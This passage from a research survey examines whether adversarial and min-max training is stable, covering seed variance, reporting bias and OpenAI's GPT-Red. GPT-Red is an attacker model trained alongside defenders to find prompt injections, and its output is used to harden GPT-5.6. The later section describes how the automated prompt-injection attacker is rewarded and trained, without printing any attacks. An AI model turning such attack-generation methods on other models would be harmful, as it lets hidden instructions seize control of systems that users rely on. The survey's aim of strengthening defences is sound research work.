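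There is even less evidence on min-max training. BigGAN's wider networks collapsed earlier, but they were image models. Among the language model experiments, R-Zero comes closest to a controlled comparison of model sizes. Its larger models peaked later, which gives no sign that size made training less stable. However, R-Zero isn't strictly min-max, and it measured benchmark scores rather than the stability of the training loop.

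A proper test would keep the data and the adversary the same, tune the learning rates separately for each model size, and repeat every run with several random seeds. It would then measure the share of runs that fail at each size.

### What the published record leaves out

Most papers on adversarial training report one to three runs per setting, which is too few to estimate how often a method fails. A method that fails 30 percent of the time has a 34 percent chance of succeeding in three runs out of three. At a failure rate of 63 percent, the chance is about 5 percent.

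Results can vary a lot between seeds even without an opponent, so a single run can mislead readers about how well a method works. Nie and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model to find equilibrium strategies for small games given as tables of numbers, with a reward based on how far each answer was from an equilibrium. On games larger than those in training, three runs with different seeds succeeded 58, 40 and 14 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for the untrained model.

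Final scores can also hide fragile training. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles*, trained a simulated robot with three reinforcement learning methods that were performing about equally well. When they briefly raised the learning rate during training, PPO collapsed permanently, while the other two methods continued normally. When a paper reports only the best checkpoint, as several group DRO and judge experiments do, readers can't see whether training collapsed.

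The bias can also run in the other direction. Researchers who propose a repair need a baseline that fails, so they may choose settings that reliably produce the failure. Ren and colleagues deliberately built a reproducible failure before they designed MSign, and *DARC* and *Triplets Better Than Pairs* both start from the instability of an earlier method. Such work can show how a failure happens, but not how common it is.

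### What OpenAI reports about training against an attacker

The largest published example of adversarial training for language models is GPT-Red, an attacker that OpenAI built to find prompt injections. Prompt injections are instructions hidden in a web page, file or other outside material to take control of a model. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained the attacker and a varied group of defenders at the same time, with about as much compute as some of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning runs.

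In each round, the attacker tries attacks on a chosen defender and submits one. The defender faces this attack while working on an ordinary task. The attacker earns a reward if the attack succeeds, and nothing if it breaks the rules. The defender earns a reward for resisting the attack and finishing its task. Because these rewards usually aren't exact opposites, the game is adversarial but not strictly min-max.

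Wallace and colleagues describe the training as "healthy and stable" and report that the attacker kept finding new strategies as the defenders improved. The variety of defenders may have helped, because an attack that exploits one defender's quirk does little against the others. The result is strong evidence that simultaneous training can work at very large scale. It doesn't show how much tuning the training needed, or how plain two-player training would have behaved with the same compute.

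OpenAI trains its public models differently. According to *GPT‑Red* (2026), OpenAI's summary of the work, the company finished training the attacker before using it to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6. Earlier attackers were used the same way for previous models, starting with GPT-5.2 according to the paper and GPT-5.3 according to the summary. Across releases, the process is repeated rounds of attack and retraining.

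OpenAI says it keeps the attacker separate for security, because it doesn't want to release a model with the attacker's skills. It does not mention instability. The resulting model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on 0.05 percent of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, and OpenAI found no loss of normal abilities.

Wallace and colleagues also explain why they moved beyond the more common approach of training a model on attacks from human testers, other language models or real incidents. These collections are limited, so models overfit to them and remain vulnerable to new attacks. The researchers were therefore concerned that a fixed adversary was too weak, not that training against a learning one was unstable. We can't tell from OpenAI's experience whether other developers have tried simultaneous training and abandoned it.
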